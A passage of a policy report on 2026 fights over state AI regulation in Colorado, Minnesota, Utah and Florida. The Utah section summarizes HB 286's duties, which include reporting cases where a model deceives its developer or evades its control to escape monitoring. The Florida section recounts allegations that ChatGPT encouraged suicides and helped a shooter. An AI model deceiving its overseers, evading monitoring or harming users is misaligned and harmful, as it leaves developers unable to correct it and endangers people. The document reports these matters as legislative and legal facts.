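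A federal rule overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Congress has passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with, so the FTC's assignment was an attempt to find a conflict in an old statute. The argument is that if a state makes a developer change a true answer into a false one, the developer deceives its customers, which federal law forbids. But reducing bias in a hiring program may not make its output false. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also denies that the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

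The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so a developer can challenge a duty to publish information. The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people equal protection of the laws. A company can make arguments under either amendment without relying on the Justice Department or any federal AI policy. But these arguments work only against particular provisions, so a victory over Colorado's discrimination rules would have little effect on a Utah law on chatbots.

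Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but an agency can add only conditions that Congress has authorized. The law that created the broadband program was about internet access, not AI. A state that lost broadband funding could argue that the president had imposed a condition without authorization, just after the Senate had removed that condition from a bill. But the Senate's vote did not change the broadband law, so it would not settle the case.

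The task force may also use any other legal ground the department can find, as Arnold and Bullock note in an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, and this flexibility proved useful.

### What the order had produced by December 2026

Much of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list. The order's broadband penalty would apply to states on the list, and the FCC's 90-day deadline would begin only once the department published it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the list was more than a month overdue.

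| Assignment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Still missing in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Postponed; states were still waiting on September 30 |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Draft issued for comment on July 1 |
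| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Dependent on the list |
| Proposal for Congress | None | Framework published on March 20 |

The attorney general created the task force in a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The attorney general or a designee chairs it, and its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. The executive order lets the task force choose laws beyond those the Commerce Department refers to it. The Justice Department acted without waiting for a referral, although JD Supra's analysis had assumed it would need one.

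xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9 to block Colorado's AI discrimination law, which was due to take effect on June 30. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring to disclose information and prevent discrimination. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, 2026).

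It is unclear whether the new task force was responsible. The department's announcement quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil divisions. Axios asked whether the case was part of the work Trump had ordered but got no immediate answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. That ruling became unnecessary on May 14, when Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration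 targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) points out that the FTC's draft statement, issued in July, still used the repealed Colorado law as its main example.

The department's second intervention, in Minnesota, was more cautious. In May the state had banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The closely divided legislature passed the ban 197 to 1, so nearly every Republican supported it. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department criticized the law for going further than federal law but took no position on whether the judge should block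 it.

The judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to a passage quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). That finding concerns xAI's delay, so it does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

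In both cases the department supported a lawsuit xAI had started. It is not known to have started its own suit against a state over an AI law, or to have gone to court against a Republican-led state. When Republicans in Utah proposed an AI bill the White House disliked, the White House sent them a memo instead. In November 2026 the department created another AI task force, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

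The funding threat also had a broader and less intended effect, which was to delay the money. On March 6 the agency that runs the broadband program postponed its guidance on how states could spend the $21 billion and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised House members new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September the agency offered some of the money for connecting homes that earlier rounds had missed, but Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that rules for other uses were not imminent.

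So states with little or no AI law were waiting along with California. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on September 30 that six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, had written to Lutnick to demand the guidance. The delay had several causes, including the number of comments the agency received, and the AI condition may not have been the main one. Meanwhile, the government had approved every state's construction plans, including those of California and Illinois, so the dispute over AI laws did not stop states from building networks.

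### Did the administration get what it wanted without Congress?

Opponents of preemption can point out that Congress refused twice in 2025 to override state AI laws and, by late November 2026, had still not passed a law doing so. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that state legislatures had seen more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some by Republicans. In Illinois, a bill requiring the largest developers to hire independent auditors passed almost unanimously, although its sponsor knew about Trump's threat.

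Colorado is the best evidence for the opposite reading. Trump named one law, his Justice Department challenged it, and the state replaced it within a month. Federal pressure probably made the state act faster and strengthened the companies' position, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. The dispute was already going the industry's way when the department joined it. Colorado officials had delayed the law before, and efforts to amend it were under way when xAI sued. According to Proskauer, the company sued partly because it feared those efforts would not succeed in time.

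Federal pressure could also have a less visible effect, by leading legislators to quietly weaken bills or never introduce them. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI laws by about the middle of the year, and suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws. This is possible, but the count is weak evidence for it, because four legislatures, including Texas's, hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and some states had already passed their main AI laws in 2025. State lawmakers were also moving from broad rules on bias toward narrower ones on chatbots and children, partly because governors had vetoed or weakened the broad bills.

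On balance, the resistance preserved the legal power of states to regulate AI, which it had fought for. The administration gained some influence over how states used that power, mainly in Colorado. It had so far avoided a revolt by Republican officials partly because it targeted a Democratic state's rules on algorithmic discrimination, which few Republicans wanted to defend, and because Hawley and Sacks could both dislike "woke" AI. A lawsuit against a child-safety law in Arkansas or Florida would have tested party loyalty much more, but the Justice Department had not brought one.

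## Utah's AI transparency bill

In Utah, the administration opposed a Republican child-safety bill while it was still before the legislature, rather than challenging it in court after it passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, introduced House Bill 286 in January 2026. It would have required the largest AI companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children. On February 12 the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo opposing the bill, and the legislative session ended on March 6 without a floor vote on it.

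Fiefia, the son of Tongan immigrants, worked in sales at Google and later managed a team that helped companies use one of its early AI models. Riccardi (2026) reports in *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* that the work convinced him that large technology firms cared about profit rather than "doing right for the human race". He entered the Utah House in January 2025. That year he wrote a letter asking Utah's U.S. senators to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, and House Republican leaders joined him, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

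### What the bill required

In the version the committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) applied to companies that had used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Most of the duties applied only to those companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

The bill required each of these large developers to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. It covered cases in which a model helped someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The Republican bill also covered a model "evading control" of its developer or user, and loss of control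 is the danger that most worries advocates of a halt.

A company had to explain in the plan how it decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It also had to cover models it uses only internally, including the risk that one might get around human oversight.

The bill also required a second plan, on child protection, from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. These companies had to assess whether a chatbot might treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a company had to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but it could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger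 national security.

Companies had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and 24 hours to alert the police or another safety agency if lives were in immediate danger. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model and some cases in which a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring. Every three months, companies also had to send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

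The bill barred companies from punishing employees who reported dangers or violations and required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a company's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just met the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The bill gave families no new right to sue over harm to a child, but it left their existing rights intact.

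HB 286 belongs at step two on the scale of limits, which covers disclosure and child-safety duties. Companies would have set their own danger thresholds, and Utah could not have stopped a release over a disagreement with those thresholds. But the bill was somewhat stricter than pure disclosure because companies would have had to follow their published plans. A company that promised outside testing and then skipped it would have broken the law.

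### From the committee to the memo

The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Fiefia told the committee that he did not want to control how companies build AI. He summed up his request as "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

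The bill reached the House floor on February 5. Fiefia told his colleagues about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family is suing OpenAI. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside without a vote.

By then White House officials had probably already contacted Fiefia. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story in mid-February, reported that officials had urged him in several conversations over the previous two weeks not to go ahead with the bill. According to an unnamed source, they suggested no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and one official said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

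In the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Some accounts, including Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), date the memo February 15, when the press reported it. The White House addressed the memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the majority leader of the Utah Senate, although the bill was still in the Utah House. Two months earlier, Cullimore had said he did not expect Trump's executive order to interfere with Utah's plans, according to Cabrera (2025).

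Fiefia responded politely, describing the memo in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) as a sign of "future partnership and dialogue". That description is hard to reconcile with the word "unfixable". He still needed the votes of Republicans who did not want to quarrel with the president.

### The administration's reasons

Senator Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored HB 286 in the Utah Senate, said that the White House had raised national-security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz was a little more specific, telling reporters that he could understand the administration's objection to a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security".

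The bill imposed duties on companies, not on the federal government, and excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A better argument against the bill would be that a small state office would have collected reports on stolen models and failed safeguards that foreign spies would want. Utah could have kept those reports confidential, but it might have struggled to protect them from hackers. The White House did not make this argument publicly, so it may not have been its concern.

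Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive. He pointed out that David Sacks, then the AI czar, had pushed to loosen export controls on Nvidia chips bound for China, a step Toscano considered far more dangerous than Fiefia's bill.

A simpler explanation is that the White House wanted no new state rules while Congress considered a national standard. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that it was asking states to hold off on almost all AI laws in the meantime. HB 286 also resembled a California law that Sacks had criticized. If a Republican state had adopted similar rules, he would have found it harder to present them as a Democratic project. An article in Compact, a magazine popular with the populist right, emphasized that Sacks had defended the December order as a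 response to "woke ideology" in Democratic states, but the White House was now attacking a Republican bill that had nothing to do with it.

Critics also accused the White House of breaking its word on child safety, which the December order had exempted from preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the administration's talk of protecting children "lip service". In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), an unnamed White House official replied that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children.

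The critics were wrong on the law, because the exemption covered only the proposal that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. Much of HB 286 also had nothing to do with children. But if the administration had objected only to the catastrophic-risk provisions, it could have asked Fiefia to drop them and keep the child protection plans. By Axios' account it did not, so the critics had reason to doubt how much protection the exemption offered.

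### How other Republicans responded

Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said at a Politico event in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states". He had less objection to companies developing models to compete with China, but said he objected "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". This argument supports the child-safety half of HB 286 much better than the half on catastrophes. Cabrera reports that Republican leaders in Utah made a similar distinction because they feared that rules on development would drive companies abroad.

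Fifty-one Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on March 3 that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to pressure lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere. They asked the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the nonprofit that published the letter, also organized it, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026).

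The signers were a small share of the roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators. Thirteen came from Ohio and only two from Utah, Representative Paul Cutler and Senator Heidi Balderree. Fiefia did not sign. Like the Republican governors in June 2025, the legislators praised Trump's AI policy and argued that state laws fit his goal of "accelerating innovation". They mentioned risks at leading AI labs but did not ask for any particular limit.

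Some conservatives did write about more extreme dangers. A columnist in the Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, warned that an autonomous superintelligence could harm people or help others do so. Even so, the columnist asked only for disclosure, through HB 286, which would have required companies to publish their safety standards.

### Did the memo kill the bill?

The action log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill tracker's page, shows that Snider's motion to set the bill aside came before the memo. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the motion, and many accounts treat the memo as the reason the bill stalled.

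| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27 | A House committee approves HB 286, 8 to 0 |
| Around the start of February | White House officials begin urging Fiefia to drop it |
| February 5 | The House sets the bill aside |
| February 12 | The White House sends its memo |
| February 20 | The House passes Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, 68 to 1 |
| March 3 | The House returns HB 286 to its Rules Committee; 51 legislators write to Trump |
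| March 5 | The Senate rejects the chatbot bill, 12 to 15 |
| March 6 | The session ends, and the House files HB 286 with the bills that did not pass |

The House set the bill aside a week before the memo, so the memo cannot explain that decision. The private conversations could explain it if House leaders knew of them by February 5, but no public evidence shows that they did. Snider may have had other reasons, such as doubts among members outside the committee.

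More likely, the memo kept the bill from coming back. The House still had about three weeks to take up the bill when the memo arrived, and Schultz soon expressed sympathy for the administration's objections. He promised to keep studying HB 286, but said the House would "for sure" move forward with the chatbot bill. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" HB 286. She supported the bill and may have preferred to blame outsiders, but her account is consistent with the timing.

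Without the memo, HB 286 would probably have had a good chance in the House. Its chances in the Senate were less certain, since senators rejected the narrower chatbot bill (PRIA, 2026). That bill would have required companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners, to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. It would also have banned chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. It failed even though Cullimore himself sponsored it in the Senate and the White House is not known to have sent a memo against it. Senators who rejected a narrow child-safety bill might well have rejected a broader one too. However, some of them may have been wary of the White House by then, so federal pressure may have contributed to the chatbot bill's defeat alongside local doubts.

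Senator Dan McCay, a Republican and one of the skeptics, told Riccardi that HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Little in the bill's text supports that claim. Its duties did not apply only to companies based in Utah, so a large developer could not have avoided them just by moving its offices to another state, and most start-ups fell below both thresholds.

The memo contained no threat, but Trump's December order had already put broadband money at risk for states with AI laws his administration disliked. In Virginia, Democrats shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills partly because they feared losing that money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. Schultz spoke of national security rather than money, and Utah's Republicans also did not want to fight a president of their own party.

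Opponents of preemption had the easier task in July 2025, when they only had to remove a clause, but in Utah the White House did. It only had to discourage House leaders from reviving a bill they had already set aside, and no legislator had to vote against protecting children. The 51 legislators who objected could not change this, because 49 of them had no vote in Utah. In 2025, House Republican leaders had defended Utah's right to regulate AI, which required only a letter. They did not exercise that right in 2026, when doing so meant backing a particular bill against the president's wishes.

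### What Utah passed, and Fiefia's election to the Senate

Utah did pass some narrower measures. HB 276, by Republican Ariel Defay, deals with fake intimate images and standards for tracing where digital content came from, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026). It became law in March, as did HB 273, Defay's bill on classroom technology. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that four other AI bills failed, including HB 286 and the chatbot bill.

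Defying the White House did not visibly hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. He challenged McCay in the June 23 primary for a state Senate seat and won by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He had made AI regulation central to his campaign and attacked the industry's political spending, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In November he won the seat with about 55 percent of the vote in preliminary results.

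The primary was not a referendum on HB 286, however. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, including Senate President Stuart Adams. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) attributes his defeat partly to anger over a data center. In an interview with the Salt Lake Tribune (2026), McCay blamed high prices and a general wish for change. When Riccardi watched Fiefia meet a dozen Republican activists in April, it was Fiefia who wanted to begin with AI, and he joked that it was all he talked about. One guest was not sure whether to be scared of AI.

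When asked there about defying Trump, Fiefia said that standing up for states' rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was in power. He says he will keep working on AI in the Senate, but Congress might limit what he can do. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states from setting their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Those requirements made up most of HB 286. The federal bill would still let Utah protect minors.

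## Florida under Governor DeSantis

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wanted state AI laws as much as Fiefia did, and he had far more power to get them. He could set the agenda for a legislative session and call lawmakers back if they ignored it. He got a law on data centers in the spring of 2026, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, twice blocked the governor's rules for chatbots. In June the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing state laws.

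### What DeSantis proposed

DeSantis announced his program on December 4, 2025, a week before Trump signed the order against state AI laws. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Press Office, 2025) lists fourteen proposals, nine on AI and five on data centers.

DeSantis called the AI proposals a "bill of rights". Parents would be able to read a child's conversations with a chatbot, limit the hours of use, and get a warning if the child showed worrying behavior. Companies would have to tell customers when they were talking to an AI, and get a person's consent before using an AI-made likeness to sell a product. Nobody could offer AI as a licensed therapist. Insurers could not use AI alone to deny a claim, and state regulators could inspect their models for unfair practices. Government agencies could not use DeepSeek or other Chinese AI tools.

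DeSantis wanted to stop utilities from charging residents more to serve hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. He also wanted to end taxpayer subsidies, let local governments refuse construction, protect water supplies, and keep data centers off farmland.

These ideas went through the legislature in separate bills, with very different results.

| Subject | Bill | Florida Senate | Florida House | Result |
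|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, disclosure, likeness, privacy | SB 482 | Passed 35–2 on March 4 | No floor vote | Died on March 13 |
| The same subjects, in a special session | SB 2-D | Passed 37–1 on April 28 | Not taken up | Died on April 29 |
| AI in insurance claims | HB 527 | Died in committee on March 13 | Passed 108–0 on March 5 | Failed |
| Data centers | SB 484 | Passed 31–6 | Passed 92–16 | Signed on May 7 |

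### The AI bill that the House refused

Republican state senator Tom Leek filed SB 482 on December 22, according to Jacksonville Today's *AI ‘Bill of Rights’ proposed in Florida Senate* (2025). The version the Senate passed, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), opens with a list of twelve rights, including the right to know whether one is talking to a human. Most of the list would have had little legal effect, because the same section states that it creates no new rights.

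The enforceable rules came later in the bill, and the strictest were for companion chatbots. A minor would have needed a parent's consent to open an account. The parent could have obtained copies of every conversation, set daily limits, and received an alert if the child expressed a wish to hurt themselves or someone else. The company would have had to remind minors at least once an hour that the chatbot was not human, and take reasonable measures to keep it from producing material harmful to minors. The state could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, and a minor could have claimed up to $10,000 from a company that broke the rules knowingly or recklessly.

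Adults would also have received an hourly notice that they were talking to a bot. AI companies could not have sold users' personal information without first removing whatever identified the user. SB 482 left out DeSantis's proposals on insurance and AI therapy.

SB 482 was mainly a step-two bill on the scale of limits, with a small element of liability. Florida's senators were not debating a halt, even indirectly. Unlike Fiefia's bill in Utah, SB 482 did not require anyone to plan for catastrophes or report the theft of a model, and none of its rules depended on how powerful a model was. When the Senate considered the bill again in April, the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) described superintelligence as "strictly theoretical". It relied on a 2019 Forbes article and classed ChatGPT as a system that can do only what it is programmed to do.

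Republicans Erin Grall and Don Gaetz were the only senators to vote against SB 482 in March. A similar House bill had stalled in a subcommittee, and Perez would not bring up the Senate's version. Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) quotes his explanation that "the federal government should take care of AI". He added that the White House and the Florida House had both made their positions clear.

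Deference to Trump is a plausible reason for what the House did, but it does not fully explain it. The day after Perez spoke, the House voted unanimously for an AI rule, the insurance bill. Perez could have defended that vote by arguing that states have always regulated insurance. But deference does not explain why the House passed a bill on only one of child safety and data centers, when the preemption proposal in Trump's December order exempted both.

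The other likely reason is a feud. News From The States counted SB 482 among several casualties of relations so bad that the House and Senate could hardly negotiate a budget. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration of AI* (2026) reports that Perez and DeSantis had also long quarreled. The two motives probably reinforced each other, since the president's position gave Perez a respectable reason to deny a rival a victory.

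DeSantis tried again on April 15, adding AI and vaccine exemptions to a special session on congressional maps. When the session opened on April 28, Perez told members that the House would not consider either subject because nobody there had filed a bill on it (WLRN, 2026). The argument was weak because few members would file a bill that their speaker had promised to ignore. According to *'Political Shenanigans'* (Costeines, 2026), DeSantis complained that voters had elected Republicans to protect them from the "Big Tech cartel" and that not one House Republican had bothered to file a bill. The Senate passed the bill again that day, with only Grall opposed, and it died in the House the next day.

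The House never held a floor vote on the chatbot rules, so nobody knows how many of its Republicans opposed them. The Senate votes are better evidence of Republican opinion, though senators could vote for a popular child-safety bill knowing that the House would probably stop it.

The insurance bill would have required a qualified person to review a claim independently before an insurer denied it, according to the *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026) by AIF, a business lobby that opposed the bill. DeSantis had proposed this protection, and the bill passed the House with no votes against it. It then died in the Rules Committee of the Senate, the chamber that was friendlier to him.

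In November 2026 Sam Garrison, who succeeded Perez as speaker, urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent after two years of deferring to Washington (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). A chatbot law therefore looks more likely in 2027, but DeSantis will have left office by then.

### What the data-center law does

The new law on data centers, SB 484, deals mainly with who pays for electricity. A utility that builds power lines or a power plant for one huge customer can spread the cost across everyone's bills. If that customer closes or goes bankrupt, the other customers keep paying. DeSantis said at the signing that Floridians should not pay "one more red cent" because of a hyperscale data center, according to WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026).

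The Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates electric utilities, must now approve separate prices and terms for "large load customers". *Florida Senate Bill 484*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, defines these as customers with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts at one location. That is roughly the average use of 35,000 homes. These customers must pay for their own connections and for the extra generation and transmission they need, and the terms must protect other customers from the risk of unpaid bills. A company cannot avoid the rules by splitting one site's demand among several accounts. The terms may not prevent a utility from cutting a data center's power in an emergency. Utilities had until October 1, 2026, to submit their proposals.

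Local governments keep their ordinary planning and zoning powers over these sites, so a county can refuse a data center or set conditions for it. They also do not have to treat a data center as an electric substation, a type of facility that state law makes easier to build. These provisions took effect when DeSantis signed the law, and most of the others took effect on July 1. The law imposes no moratorium, and its use of "maintain" suggests that legislators were protecting an existing power rather than creating one.

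Water management districts get a separate permit process for large data centers and can require the centers to use some reclaimed water. The legislature also ordered an independent study, due by July 2027, of data centers' effects on the economy, the environment and public health.

DeSantis called the result both "watered down" and "a pretty strong first step". The Florida Senate's official summary of the final bill, *CS/CS/SB 484*, mentions no ban on subsidies or on building on farmland. The House also resisted stricter rules on secrecy. The original bill would have barred agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. The final law still lets a project stay confidential for 12 months, but no longer lets data centers extend that by another 12.

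Local control also lets a community accept a data center that the governor's staff dislike. In April the city commission of Fort Meade approved an agreement for a 4.4-million-square-foot center on a former phosphate mine. DeSantis's commerce secretary, Alex Kelly, called the project "fundamentally flawed" and later spoke of protecting water from "a quick deal", though the center was expected to use at most 50,000 gallons a day, about as much as 170 households. Objections like Kelly's concern where a data center goes and who pays for it.

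### The suit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican and DeSantis's former chief of staff, sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. No state had sued OpenAI and Altman before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Every claim rests on existing Florida consumer law or on the general law of negligence, defective products and public nuisance, so Uthmeier did not need SB 482.

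The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims. Four allege violations of the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, including one that uses the federal standard for collecting data from children under 13. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every claim except fraudulent misrepresentation.

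Uthmeier mainly argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, including that of Adam Raine, and that it makes some teenagers dependent and weakens users' critical thinking. He also alleges that it helped the gunman who killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025 by telling him when the student union was busiest and how to operate his handgun. The state says tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

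The evidence for these harms varies in quality. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT told a particular user, though the state still has to prove that the answers contributed to the violence. The studies on loneliness and dependence are less direct. In one that Uthmeier cites, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may use it more.

Uthmeier bases the claim of gross negligence on OpenAI's handling of safety. He alleges that the company tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months so that it could release the model a day before a Google launch, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. He also alleges that Altman promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research on controlling advanced AI, but that the research team received only 1 or 2 percent.

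Some of the complaint concerns human extinction. Uthmeier quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. In his defective design claim, he counts extinction among the dangers that outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. This is an unusual argument for a Republican attorney general to make in court. It is also a weak part of the case, because Altman was writing about future machines and a court has to judge the product that OpenAI sold to Floridians.

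The state wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and an order to stop the unlawful practices. It specifically asks the court to bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. Since the alleged practices include offering a product "without adequate safety testing", a broad order could in effect require more testing. Uthmeier does not ask the court to limit the power of future models or stop OpenAI from training them.

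OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more state attorneys general sued in October. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on Florida's claims by early December 2026.

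### DeSantis's reasons

In June 2026, while Congress was considering new proposals to override state AI laws, DeSantis objected that preemption without a federal framework would be "amnesty for Big Tech". Whether preemption would also end a lawsuit like Uthmeier's depends on the wording of the federal law. A law that preserved ordinary consumer-protection and product-liability claims would probably let the suit continue, but could still stop Florida from passing another bill like SB 482.

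The objection does not show whether DeSantis would accept preemption if the federal rules were strict, as Blackburn said she would in 2025. He has also defended state authority for its own sake, so he might oppose even a strict federal law if it prevented Florida from going further. Perez also reasoned from the fact that Congress had not acted, but he concluded that Florida should wait.

DeSantis's other reasons for regulating AI include protecting children and holding down electricity bills, which both led to detailed rules in his proposals. He also talks about employment, and disputes claims about how many jobs data centers create. But little in his program would keep a company from replacing workers with AI, apart from the ban on AI therapists and the limit on automated insurance decisions.

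DeSantis also has a broader concern for human dignity. He has warned of an "age of darkness and deceit" if nobody restrains AI, and WUSF reports that he worries about what more mature AI will do to humanity. Of his concerns, this is the closest to the fears behind a halt, but the proposals he attached to it, such as disclosure and consent for the use of a person's likeness, deal with deception and exploitation by existing systems.

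DeSantis is not known to have asked for a limit on how capable AI may become. None of his fourteen proposals would restrict the training of models or require developers to test them for dangerous abilities before release. At the May signing he said he was excited about technology for defense, robotics and medical research, and complained that companies were using too much of AI's power for "consumer-facing slop".

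## The 2026 negotiations over a national AI standard

When DeSantis complained in 2026 about preemption without a federal framework, several people in Washington were already offering one. In 2025 Republican leaders had asked Congress to block state AI laws first and perhaps write federal rules later. Now they proposed that Congress override some state laws in exchange for setting federal rules in the same bill. The change was partly a response to Blackburn and others, who had complained that the state-law moratorium did not replace the protections it removed. Such a trade could also attract Democrats, whose votes an ordinary bill needs in the Senate. Congress had not passed any version of it by December 2026.

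### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the proposal for Congress that Trump had ordered in December, a short list of recommendations rather than a bill. The administration wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would also lose the power to punish a developer because someone else had used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own agencies' use of AI.

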